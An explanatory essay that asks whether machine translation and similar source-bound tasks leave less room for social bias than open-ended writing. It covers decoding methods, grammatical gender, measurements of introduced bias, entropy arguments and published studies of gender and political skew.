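# Can bias arise when the source text limits the output? Machine translation and similar tasks

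## How translation systems work and what counts as bias in them

Machine translation automatically converts text from one language into another. In February 2025, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, ran two Finnish sentences, "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja", through DeepL and Google Translate and got "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The Finnish pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she", so the source doesn't specify either person's gender. A human translator with only these two sentences would also have to choose an English pronoun (or use "they"), but the systems' choices match a familiar stereotype about which jobs men and women do.

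Apart from choosing pronouns, the systems had very little freedom. Their English output had to mention a doctor and a nurse, and it could not add a setting, a plot or other characters. A chatbot asked for a story about a doctor and a nurse has to invent such details, and each one could introduce prejudice. This difference raises the question of whether bias is a smaller problem in translation, and in similar tasks such as summarisation, than in free writing.

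### Two kinds of text generation

Source-conditioned generation means producing text by transforming a given input. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) calls this directed generation and gives translation, summarisation and data-to-text generation (such as turning a table of match statistics into a written report) as examples. Open-ended generation, such as writing a story or continuing a passage, starts from a prompt that leaves most of the content free. The output still has to fit the prompt, but many quite different outputs would fit.

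The difference is one of degree. Holtzman and colleagues place goal-oriented dialogue between the two. A booking assistant must get the flight date right, but much of the surrounding wording is open. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) divides the field slightly differently, into tasks that continue a text and tasks that transform one, and counts all dialogue as continuation. That seems to fit small talk better than flight booking.

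Holtzman and colleagues describe the output of directed generation as "tightly scoped by the input". They use the phrase to explain why dull and repetitive text is less of a problem in translation than in stories. They were not discussing social bias, so applying the phrase to bias requires a further argument.

### From source sentence to translation

Current systems work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Stap (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, gives the standard model. Write $x$ for the source sentence and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ for a translation of $m$ tokens. Then

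$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens written before position $t$. The probability of a whole translation is the probability of its first token given the source, times the probability of the second token given the source and the first token, and so on to the end.

The system first converts each token of the source into a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its surroundings. It then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the translation. A decoding method (the procedure that turns these probabilities into one output text) picks a token, the system computes new probabilities with that token in place, and the cycle repeats until the translation is complete. Developers train the model that produces these probabilities by adjusting it until it gives high probability to the human translations in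 its training data.

The source is only a condition in the formula. It makes some tokens far more probable and others far less, but no rule excludes tokens that would misstate the source. When the source doesn't specify something, such as the sex of the Finnish nurse, the probabilities come mostly from patterns in the training text.

As a toy example of decoding, suppose the model translates the nurse sentence alone and gives "She" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "He" 0.3. If "is a nurse" has a combined probability of 0.9 after either word, then "She is a nurse" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and "He is a nurse" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

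The simplest decoding method, greedy search, takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss a good translation that starts with a slightly less probable word. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial translations at each step. With a beam size of $k$, it extends each of $k$ partial translations by every possible next token, scores the results, keeps the best $k$ and continues. At the end it returns the most probable complete translation it has found. With $k = 2$, the search would carry both "She" and "He" forward and return "She is a nurse" every time.

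Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so about three outputs in ten would begin with "He". The choice of decoding method can therefore affect how skewed the output looks, even with the same model. Drawing from the full vocabulary risks producing nonsense, because the small probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up. Top-k sampling therefore restricts the draw to the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Developers can also lower a setting called temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens before the draw.

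Beam search suits translation much better than stories. When Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an early language model, the opening of a news item about unicorns in the Andes and used beam search with a beam of 32, the output repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. According to Stap, beam search remains the predominant method in production translation systems, typically with a beam of 4 to 10. Much wider beams often make translations worse, even though they search more possibilities.

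Some newer systems select translations in a more elaborate way. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, entered in an annual translation competition. A large language model (LLM), a general text model that can translate when asked, produces a series of candidate translations in response to a prompt that asks for refinements. LLMs then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes becomes the output.

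### Dedicated translation systems and LLMs

Until recently most translation systems were encoder-decoder models. The encoder processes the whole source sentence at once, so its representation of each token can draw on the words before and after it. The decoder writes the translation from left to right. At each step it uses its own earlier output and, through a separate mechanism called cross-attention, the encoder's representation of the source. Developers train these systems on parallel corpora, which are collections of sentences paired with human translations, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament.

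Most LLMs have only a decoder. They learn to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it, mainly on monolingual text. To get a translation, the user includes the source in the prompt. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a prompt with a one-line instruction to translate the following text from English into Italian, the English sentence, and the label "Italian:", which the model then continued. The formula above still applies, with the instruction added to the condition. But the instruction, the source and the unfinished translation now form a single sequence, and translating is only one of many things the model could do with it. Stap traces the basic ability to translate to bilingual snippets that happen to occur in the training text. Developers often train the model further on translations.

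Manna and colleagues note that by 2026 the leading translation systems are predominantly LLMs. These models have also reached the mass market. Yao (2026) writes in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that the service relied on statistical methods in 2006, moved to neural networks in 2016 and now uses Google's Gemini models. She puts Google's translation traffic at around a trillion words a month. Google introduced the new text translation gradually, starting in only the US and India and pairing English with nearly 20 of the almost 250 languages the service supports (Google, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*).

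In at least one recent comparison, LLMs scored much higher than a commercial translation service. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports average scores over four translation benchmarks, with two LLMs as judges and a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.8 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 89.9, while Microsoft Translator scored 71.1. The three LLMs ran in a "thinking" mode, working through the problem before answering. Tencent's own translation model, which is much smaller and ran without that step, scored 88.5.

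Encoder-decoder models, the older design, can still have an advantage where a clear separation of input and output matters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that the field switched to decoder-only models without a rigorous comparison. In their tests of models with up to about 8 billion parameters, encoder-decoder LLMs did as well as or better than decoder-only ones on various tasks after both kinds were trained to follow instructions.

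### Grammatical gender

Many of the best-known examples of biased translation involve grammatical gender, a system in which nouns and the words that agree with them take masculine, feminine or other forms. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) sorts languages into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, mark gender only in a few basic words such as "sister" and "brother". English is a "notional gender" language, with mostly neutral nouns but separate pronouns, "he" and "she". Spanish and Arabic have full grammatical gender.

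Turkish is genderless, so "O iyi bir arkadaş" translates both "He is a good friend" and "She is a good friend". The Spanish translations, "Él es un buen amigo" and "Ella es una buena amiga", differ in the pronoun, article, adjective and noun. Hungarian is also genderless, but its speakers can specify that a person is a woman. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) gives the example of *doktornő*, "female doctor", which adds the suffix *-nő*, "woman", to the neutral word for doctor.

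Grammatical gender is usually arbitrary for objects. The word for "moon" is masculine in German, feminine in French and neuter in Greek, and this misrepresents nobody. For people, gender generally conveys information about the person. "I am a nurse" becomes "Io sono un infermiere" in Italian if the speaker is a man and "Io sono un'infermiera" if she is a woman, so the translation system is forced to choose a gender that the English doesn't specify. Translation can also remove this information. When the Spanish *amiga* becomes the Turkish *arkadaş*, the reader can no longer tell that the friend is a woman.

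### What counts as bias

"Bias" has several meanings in this field. Engineers use "length bias" to describe the tendency of beam search to favour short translations, a technical problem that does not single out any social group. Bias in the social sense is a systematic skew that harms or misrepresents a group. This is close to the definition of Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, who count a translation model as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A single wrong pronoun could be chance, so showing bias normally requires testing many sentences. It also requires a judgement about which skews are harmful and to whom, which cannot be made using metrics alone.

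Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues divide the harms into two broad classes. One class, representational harms, affects how a group appears in language and takes two forms. Under-representation makes a group less visible, for example when a system refers to most of the women in a text as men, or cannot refer to non-binary people. The historian of science Londa Schiebinger put an interview with herself through a commercial translation system and found that the output repeatedly referred to her as "he", despite several feminine references in the text. Stereotyping spreads a generalisation about a group, as when a system uses feminine forms for teachers and masculine forms for lecturers.

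The other class, allocational harm, concerns who gets resources and opportunities. In translation this mostly means poorer service. A woman who has to correct every masculine form in a translation of her biography spends time that a man would not.

It helps to measure under-representation and stereotyping separately, because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. "He is a doctor. She is a nurse" mentions one man and one woman, so a pronoun count would show no imbalance, but the sentences follow a textbook stereotype. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues use the example of hairdressers to point out that more feminine forms in the output need not mean less bias if they appear only where the stereotype predicts them.

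### Carried-over and introduced bias

Suppose someone asks for a Spanish version of "Women are too emotional to be judges." The accurate translation, "Las mujeres son demasiado emocionales para ser juezas", is prejudiced, but this is carried-over bias, meaning that the prejudice was already in the source text. A faithful translation adds, drops and changes nothing, so softening the claim would make the translation less offensive but also less faithful.

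Introduced bias is a skew in the output that comes from the system rather than the source. Manna and colleagues give an example from ChatGPT in September 2025. The English sentence referred to a housekeeper as "he", but the Italian translation used *la governante*, a feminine form, which contradicted the gender given in the source. One such error could be an accident, but it becomes evidence of bias if similar errors follow the stereotype much more often than they go against it.

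Introduced bias is harder to identify when the source leaves a person's gender open, because no single output is necessarily wrong. Rescigno and colleagues handle this with an annotation scheme in which annotators mark each person in the English text as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and mark Italian words only where the form visibly shows gender. If an ambiguous person in the English has a gendered form in the Italian, the system added the gender. Some of these additions are unavoidable in Italian, but a strong lean towards the masculine across many of them is avoidable and counts as introduced bias.

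Only introduced bias tests whether a source text limits bias. A system that faithfully repeats a prejudiced sentence has used none of its freedom, and if such repetitions counted, its measured bias would depend largely on what people gave it to translate. (Carried-over prejudice can still hurt readers, and whether services should flag it is a fair question, but a separate one.)

The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. An English writer may use "chairman" for one particular man or, by old habit, for whoever holds the post. A masculine noun in the translation is right in the first case. In the second, it arguably repeats the writer's convention, though a neutral noun might fit the meaning better. Distinguishing these cases usually takes more context than one sentence, but 118 of the 133 papers on gender in machine translation that Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues reviewed worked on single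 sentences.

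## The argument that a source text leaves less room for bias

A system working from a source seems to have fewer opportunities to introduce bias than one writing freely. Steen and Markert (2023) make this argument about summaries in *Bias in News Summarization*. They note that there are many ways to summarise a news report, but the report limits which people and facts a model can mention, which might reduce how many new biases the model introduces, "as long as it is faithful". They present this as an intuition and then test it. Their results fit the condition about faithfulness, as they found very little gender bias in which people the summaries mentioned, but some evidence of it in content the models made up.

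Nobody seems to have published the same argument about translation. The closest point, in the survey by Sheng and colleagues, is about how easy bias is to measure rather than how much of it there is. Tasks that transform a text are relatively constrained, so researchers can score bias in them by counting correct outputs, such as nouns with the right gender. In open-ended tasks, they more often have to compare how a model writes about different groups.

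Still, the argument applies easily to translation, and is arguably stronger there, because a translator, unlike a summariser, doesn't normally have to decide what to leave out. When a model translates a story set in a hospital, the author has already decided who operates, who panics and who gets the blame, so the model can't introduce bias through those decisions. The model still chooses vocabulary and grammar, but a bilingual reader can check those choices against the original. A story that a chatbot invents has no original to check against, and a male surgeon in it isn't a mistake. Developers of translation systems could therefore find many biased outputs while looking for ordinary errors.

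### Four premises

Having fewer decisions to make leads to having no introduced bias only with the help of some premises that usually go unstated:

1. The source settles everything that the output must say.
2. The system obeys the source.
3. Only one rendering is acceptable, or the differences between acceptable renderings are harmless.
4. Errors fall evenly on all groups.

If all four premises hold, introduced bias is impossible. A systematic skew across many translations would have to come from either the acceptable translations or the errors. An acceptable translation adds no information about anyone, because the target language never requires information that the source lacks (premise 1). The system might prefer one acceptable wording to another, but such preferences harm nobody (premise 3). Errors do change what the source says, but they show no pattern by group (premise 4), so they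 add noise without favouring anyone.

That proof did not use premise 2. Read strictly, premise 2 means that the system never makes an error, which is true of no system and would leave premise 4 with nothing to apply to. It is more useful to read it to mean that the system does not habitually override the source and that its remaining errors are slips, which premise 4 covers. The two premises still overlap, since a system that often turned female doctors into men and rarely did the reverse would violate both. But it helps to distinguish them, because a system can also serve a group badly without overriding the source, for instance by producing clumsy translations of its dialect.

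The argument is valid, but each of its premises has counterexamples. A translator into Spanish usually has to choose a gender for the English word "nurse". Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, used sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" and found that six systems were prone to gender-biased errors in all eight target languages. A political term may have several accurate translations with different connotations. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, found that LLMs translated speeches by the European Parliament's majority parties better than those by outsider parties.

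If a premise is false, bias is possible but may not occur. A system that tossed a fair coin for every unspecified pronoun would violate premise 1 but favour neither men nor women. A defender of the argument could therefore make the weaker claim that translation should introduce almost no bias, because the premises are nearly true of translation, though far from true of stories. This claim assumes that bias increases roughly in line with the system's freedom to choose its output.

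### Measuring freedom in bits

Information theory has a standard measure of freedom in this sense. Let $Y$ be the output and $X$ the source. The entropy of the output is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

which is 0 bits if one output is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the source is known, averaged over sources:

$$H(Y \mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\,H(Y \mid X = x).$$

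The entropy of the output given the source, $H(Y \mid X)$, is never greater than the entropy of the output alone, $H(Y)$, and the two are equal only if the source carries no information about the output. So the argument is at least right that a source reduces freedom on average.

The theorem holds only on average, so knowing the source can increase the uncertainty for individual sentences. Imagine a system that translates 100 sentences. In 80 of them, the source specifies a man and the system writes "he". The other 20 leave the person's gender open, and the system writes "he" half the time. Overall, 90% of the pronouns are "he", which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Knowing the source reduces the average to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits, but for each of the 20 open sentences the uncertainty rises to a full bit. These open sentences are where a preference for one gender could show.

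Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, varied how much freedom the system has while holding nearly everything else fixed. Comparisons of translation with story writing usually involve many other differences, such as model size and output length. Riley and Chiang instead started from ordinary translation data (TED talks, from German and Chinese into English) and cut every source sentence to a set percentage of its length, in steps of ten percentage points from 100%, which is normal translation, to 0%, where the system has no source. At each level, they trained a system of the same design to produce the complete English sentence.

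One German sentence, for example, says that methane already bubbles up by itself in some shallow lakes in Alaska. At the 30% level, the system received only "Schon heute sprudelt in einigen", roughly "Already today there bubbles in some", and had to predict the rest. Many English sentences were possible given that opening. Riley and Chiang estimated the entropy from 1,000 random outputs per test sentence, and it fell as they restored more of the source.

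They looked at repetition, where a system gets stuck on a phrase, and length bias, where outputs are consistently too short or too long. They saw essentially no excess repetition with the full source, but it increased steadily as the source shrank. Length bias also got worse with less source, which surprised them because researchers mostly report it as a translation problem. The intuition that more constraint goes with fewer failures therefore holds up well for these two technical defects.

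But entropy doesn't seem to be the reason. Riley and Chiang also raised the entropy with label smoothing, which spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary during training and leaves the source unchanged, and this had very little effect on either defect. Both defects also appeared in the most probable outputs, which a search procedure looks for, but were almost absent from random samples from the same systems. So even for these defects, the number of bits of freedom was a poor predictor of how bad the output would be.

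Riley and Chiang did not measure social bias, although their design would suit it. One could count masculine and feminine forms at each level, separately for people whose gender the shortened source still specifies and people whose gender it leaves open. If bias depended only on how much freedom the source leaves, the skew in both groups should shrink as the source gets longer.

More basically, low entropy may not mean less bias, because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are and ignores which outcome gets the larger share. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97 bits for that choice, and so does a model with the two numbers swapped. A model that always writes "he" has an entropy of zero, so by this measure it has no freedom, yet it favours men as much as possible. An entropy of zero therefore doesn't show whether the source determines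 the pronoun or the model writes the same one regardless of the source.

### How a small lean becomes a large skew

A task could have 1,000 source sentences that each leave exactly one choice, between "he" and "she", and a model could favour "he" 60 to 40 in every sentence. The task is highly constrained, with at most one bit of freedom per sentence.

If the system samples, it writes "he" about 600 times and "she" about 400 times. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 15$, so most runs would produce between 570 and 630 uses of "he". If the same system, with the same probabilities, always takes the likelier word, it writes "he" 1,000 times and never writes "she".

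Lowering the temperature gives results in between. At temperature $T$, the probability of "he" becomes

$$\frac{0.6^{1/T}}{0.6^{1/T} + 0.4^{1/T}}.$$

The probability of "he" is the original 0.6 at $T = 1$. It rises to about 0.69 at $T = 0.5$, which would produce around 690 uses of "he", and it approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero.

An example shows why someone might build a system that always picks the likelier word. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 sentences are about men and 400 are about women, but the text doesn't reveal which are which. The expected number of correct pronouns is then as follows.

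| | Sampling | Always the likelier word |
|---|---|---|
| Men correctly called "he" | 360 of 600 | 600 of 600 |
| Women correctly called "she" | 160 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| All correct pronouns | 520 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |

A system that always chooses the more likely pronoun gets more pronouns right overall, but it uses the wrong one for every woman. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose this approach even without any prejudice.

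This amplification is greatest when the model's probabilities are closest to even. Always choosing the more likely word instead of sampling adds 50 uses of "he" when the lean is 95 to 5, and 490 when it is 51 to 49.

Equal totals can hide the skew, as with the Finnish doctor and nurse. If "he" is 60% likely in 500 of the sentences, all about doctors, and "she" is 60% likely in another 500, all about nurses, then always choosing the likelier pronoun produces 500 of each but makes every doctor male and every nurse female.

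This arithmetic simplifies how real systems work. A model's tendency to favor one word over another varies from sentence to sentence, and beam search scores whole sentences instead of single words. Experiments are needed to show whether the arithmetic matters in practice.

### Search and sampling in real translation systems

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared how beam search and sampling handle gendered pronouns in German-to-English translation. Beam search normally gives much better translations, so to compare the two at similar quality, they stopped training the beam search model after a third of one pass through the data. That model and a fully trained model using sampling both scored 16.2 on BLEU, a measure of how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference translation.

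When the reference contained "she", the sampling system also wrote "she" 35% of the time and the beam-search system 4% of the time. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search did better on masculine pronouns, which it never replaced with feminine ones, but it replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones more often than sampling did.

Some of that gap probably comes from the shortened training. A barely trained model has had little chance to learn when German *sie* means "she" and when it means "they", and it may fall back on common words for that reason alone. However, Roberts and colleagues also found a shift in the same direction in fully trained models, where lower temperatures and beam search moved the output towards masculine pronouns when translating from German or French into English.

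In translations into German, the shift went the other way, towards *sie*. That word can mean "she", "they" or "you", which makes it more common in the training data than *er* ("he") and a poor measure of how often women appear. The pattern across languages suggests that search favours the more frequent form, which in English texts about people has tended to be the masculine one.

Sampling isn't much of a remedy, because it makes the output much worse. When Roberts and colleagues switched the fully trained model from sampling to search, it gained 14 BLEU points.

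The same tendency shows up in grammar that has nothing to do with social groups. In *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024) examined a million sentences each for translation from English into French, German and Chinese. They measured how often human and machine translations kept the grammatical structure of the source, for example by translating a noun's adjective as an adjective. Under one definition of structure, human translations into French kept it 37.9% of the time and machine translations 44.7%. The figures were 45.8% and 51.8% for German, and 21.2% and 22.6% for Chinese. The machine translations were also less varied, as measured by the conditional entropy of the target structure given the source structure. For French, this was 2.23 for human translations and 1.84 for machine translations.

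To find the cause, Luo and colleagues sampled from the same models instead of using beam search. The samples were more varied than the human translations and kept the source structure less often, so the models had learned the variety and beam search was discarding it. The effect was largest for source-like structures that occurred about half the time, as one would expect if a search procedure consistently picks the slightly more likely option. But beam search also favoured source-like structures that were uncommon in human translations. A preference for the most frequent option doesn't explain this, and the researchers suspect that the design of the systems is responsible.

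An earlier study, *Lost in Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way, 2019), compared the vocabulary of machine and human translations. The researchers trained several kinds of system to translate European Parliament proceedings from English into French and Spanish. On the French test set, the human translations had 5.7 different words per thousand words of text, compared with 4.8 for an older statistical system and 2.6 for a Transformer, the neural design behind most current systems. Frequent words mostly became more frequent, and tens of thousands of less frequent ones disappeared. In Spanish, the human translators rendered "picture" as *imagen*, *visión*, *foto* and several other words. Every system used *imagen*, the most common choice, more often than the humans did, and the rarest options disappeared.

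Vanmassenhove and colleagues suspected that the same process worsens gender bias. A statistical system picks the more probable option whether it is choosing between two synonyms or between *intelligent* and *intelligente*, the masculine and feminine French forms of "smart", though a human translator would see these as very different choices. The hypothesis is plausible, but they did not count masculine and feminine forms to test it. They also left out the usual step of splitting rare words into pieces, which probably made the loss of rare words look worse than it would be in a commercial system. Because they didn't compare decoding methods, their results can't separate the effect of search from that of training. The sampling test by Luo and colleagues separates the two better.

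Other engineering decisions can change the skew while the source stays the same. *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) examines the shortcuts that companies use to make translation faster. The test sentences all specified the person's gender, as in "That physician is a funny lady!", so translating them correctly required no guessing. The researchers translated them into Spanish and German and checked whether the word for the occupation had the right gender.

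Their standard Spanish system got 80.9% right when the person's gender matched the stereotype for the job and 44.2% when it didn't. They then cut translation time by 81% by combining several shortcuts: greedy search instead of beam search, a simplified attention mechanism, fewer decoder layers and lower numerical precision. BLEU fell only from 33.2 to 31.1, but accuracy when the gender didn't match the stereotype fell from 44.2% to 34.9%. The losses were larger in German, where BLEU fell from 27.2 to 24.7 and accuracy for women in stereotypically male jobs fell from 31.6% to 14.8%. A company that monitored only BLEU would have seen a modest loss of quality and missed most of the harm.

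Greedy search was the least harmful of these shortcuts. Used alone, it changed accuracy on counter-stereotypical sentences from 44.2% to 44.9% in Spanish and from 39.7% to 39.2% in German. This doesn't conflict with the results of Roberts and colleagues. Greedy search and beam search both look for highly probable outputs, so replacing one with the other shouldn't change much, and both differ more from sampling than from each other. The simplified attention mechanism was more harmful. Used alone, it reduced accuracy in Spanish to 37.8% and lowered the BLEU score by 0.3 points.

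All of these experiments used dedicated translation systems, mostly encoder-decoder models. Services built on LLMs may sample, often at a low temperature, or choose among several candidate translations, and it is an open question how much of the effect remains in those services. Luo and colleagues cite findings that LLM translations are less literal, so at least the tendency towards source-like grammar may be weaker.

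### When beam search looks fairer

One experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Sheng and colleagues had three early language models, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, continue short prompts using greedy search, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling. On three of their bias metrics, beam search was the least biased, greedy search was a close second, and the sampling methods were the most biased.

One of these metrics, individual fairness, changes a single detail in a prompt, such as the country in "People from [country] are", and compares how positive or negative the continuations are. A score of zero means the change made no difference. XLNet scored 0.08 with beam search and 0.30 with nucleus sampling, and GPT-2 scored 0.19 and 0.36. Another metric compares which words appear near feminine and masculine terms. The gaps between the two decoding methods were much smaller on this metric, for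 example 1.90 against 2.00 for GPT-2.

Sheng and colleagues warn that low diversity may explain these scores. Across all the prompts for the fairness metrics, XLNet used 217 different words with beam search and 2,991 with nucleus sampling. One of its beam-search outputs was "Raven is known for her work." A model that writes the same empty sentence about nearly everyone treats them equally, but mainly because it has written almost nothing about them. The pattern also did not hold for every metric. Search and sampling gave similar results when Sheng and colleagues compared continuations of prompts in African American English with continuations of matching prompts in White-aligned English.

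One possible explanation for the different findings is that the most probable output is neutral in one task but not in the other. When a model continues a sentence about a person, the most probable continuation is often bland and suits any group, so always choosing it removes differences between groups. When a translation needs a pronoun for an unspecified doctor, the most probable word is often "he", and always choosing it creates a difference. The effect of beam search on bias would then depend on whether the most probable output is neutral. This interpretation goes further than the experiments, since Sheng and colleagues didn't test translation and Roberts and colleagues didn't test text continuation.

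### Comparisons with open-ended writing

Another part of the argument is that open-ended writing contains more introduced bias, and such writing certainly contains plenty. Melanie Walsh and colleagues at the University of Washington asked six LLMs to continue children's stories about talking animals (*AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories*, UW News, 2026). The prompts followed one pattern: "And then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving…" The researchers varied the animal, the place and the temperature, and collected 23,800 responses.

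In these responses, 41% of the characters were male, 2% were female, and the remaining 57% were neutral or had no gender. Among characters with a gender, about 95% were male. Responses were masculine 65% of the time for GPT-5.1, 63% for Gemini and only 12% for Olmo 3, which used neutral characters 85% of the time. Claude had the highest share of female characters, at 4%. When Walsh and journalists from The Pudding, an online publication, had earlier given similar prompts to 1,300 people, every animal was more likely to be male, so this preference did not originate with the models.

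Temperature made little difference overall, unlike in the translation experiments, probably because many of the leans were already extreme. Birds, for example, were neutral 96% of the time, so a lower temperature couldn't raise that figure much.

The prompt about the bear leaves gender open, as a Finnish sentence with *hän* does, so a model writing the story and one translating the sentence have about equal freedom in choosing a gender. The model writing the story may even find it easier to avoid the choice, because it can call the bear "it" or use no pronouns. Walsh suspects that AI companies use such neutral wording to avoid gender bias where gender is ambiguous. A system translating "I am a nurse" into Italian has fewer neutral options, so a more constrained task can make a model more likely to choose a gender. But the story gives the model many other chances to introduce bias that the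 translation doesn't, such as in what the bear does, who helps it and who is foolish.

Bias in the input also carries over into open-ended writing. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, studied masculine generics in French, such as *les étudiants* for a group of male and female students. Psychological experiments have found that this usage leads readers to picture men, although French speakers often describe it as neutral. Doyen and Todirascu gave six LLMs everyday requests that didn't refer to any particular person. About 28% of the answers contained masculine generics when the request had none, compared with about 79% when the request used them.

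Part of that jump occurs simply because a request that mentions people is more likely to get an answer that mentions people. The share of all nouns for people that were masculine generics is a fairer measure. It was 54% to 59% without masculine generics in the request and 77% to 80% with them, so the wording of the request still had a considerable effect. In two sets of human-written answers to requests without masculine generics, the share was 61% and 65%, slightly higher than any model's share for such requests.

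Neither study shows whether open-ended writing is more biased than translation. Walsh and colleagues tested stories about animals in English, Doyen and Todirascu tested answers to open requests in French, and neither team had the same models translate anything. The percentages also have different denominators than in the translation studies, so the 2% of female characters is not comparable with the 4% of feminine pronouns that Roberts and colleagues' beam-search system recovered. A proper test would give one model both kinds of task, with the same people, occupations and target language, and count the same thing in each.

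The closest approach to such a test concerns politics. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how predictable LLMs find the texts of different parties. Their measure, perplexity, is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(t) = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)},$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the model gives to a text $t$ of $L$ tokens. A text full of words that the model didn't expect has a high perplexity. In ten languages they ranked five families of parties by the predictability of their election programmes, adjusted for length, and gave 0 points to the least predictable family and 4 to the most predictable. A model that treated all families alike would average 2 points for each. Across ten models, nationalist and radical-right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8, and social democrats between 3.0 and 3.3.

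They then compared perplexity with translation quality on speeches from the European Parliament, across 420 language pairs. Parties whose texts were less predictable to the models also tended to get worse translations. This held even when Lerner and Yvon measured perplexity on a model before it was trained to follow instructions and took the translations from the version after that training. So a difference between parties that was present without a source text remained when the model had one, although the source should have removed most of it according to the weaker version of the argument.

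This evidence also has limits. In the perplexity test, the models only assigned probabilities to existing political texts, which is related to open-ended writing but isn't the same. The parliamentary data cover just eight party groups, so the correlation rests on few data points. And some parties' speeches may be harder to translate, for instance because they use rarer words. The texts themselves would then cause both the low predictability and the poor translation.

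## How much attention bias in translation has received, and why

Most research on bias in translation concerns gender, and political parties are an unusual subject. The scarcity of reports about racial or religious bias in translation is a good reason to conclude that the source text prevents such bias only if researchers have looked for it.

### Counting the papers

Translation was one of the first examples of gender bias in language technology. Londa Schiebinger, the historian whose interview was machine-translated with "he" throughout, raised the problem in a 2014 call for scientists to take gender into account. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues quote her account of inviting Google and several language-processing experts to a workshop at Harvard. They listened for about 20 minutes and then said, "We can fix that!"

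Research on bias in translation took some years to develop. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Only 8 were about translation, compared with 54 about word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model), 20 about coreference resolution (working out who a pronoun refers to) and 17 about language modelling or dialogue.

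The survey that Sheng and colleagues published a year later covers only systems that generate text, and there the picture is different. Their overview of earlier work contains these numbers of studies, with "autocomplete" meaning that a model continues a prompt:

| Type of bias | Autocomplete | Dialogue | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 12 | 7 | 24 |
| Race | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Religion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
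| Sexuality | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Many of the autocomplete and dialogue studies appear in several rows, and a few others cover only categories outside this table, such as profession. Counting each study once gives 24 on autocomplete and dialogue together, the same number as on translation. So translation was not neglected overall, but all the translation studies were about gender. The claim of neglect fits summarisation better, since Sheng and colleagues describe summarisation as not yet well studied for social bias.

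Research on gender in translation then grew quickly. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) found 105 relevant papers in an April 2024 search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. A similar search that December, for the review by Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, found 133, of which 108 explicitly discussed bias. The others studied how systems translate gender but did not call it a bias problem.

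For comparison, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for research on every kind of social bias in multilingual and non-English language models. They found 106 papers up to the end of 2024, 97 of them in the ACL Anthology. The literature on gender in translation alone is therefore about the same size. Gamboa and colleagues left out research on bias in English text, which is a much larger literature.

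The yearly number of papers on gender in translation peaked at 32 in 2023 and fell to 28 in 2024. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues think the most likely reason is that researchers were moving to bias in LLMs across other generative tasks. One small drop is weak evidence of a trend, and the counts end in December 2024. Work has continued since then, including the 2026 studies of English-to-Italian translation by Manna and colleagues and by Rescigno and colleagues, but translation may now be getting a shrinking share of the research on bias.

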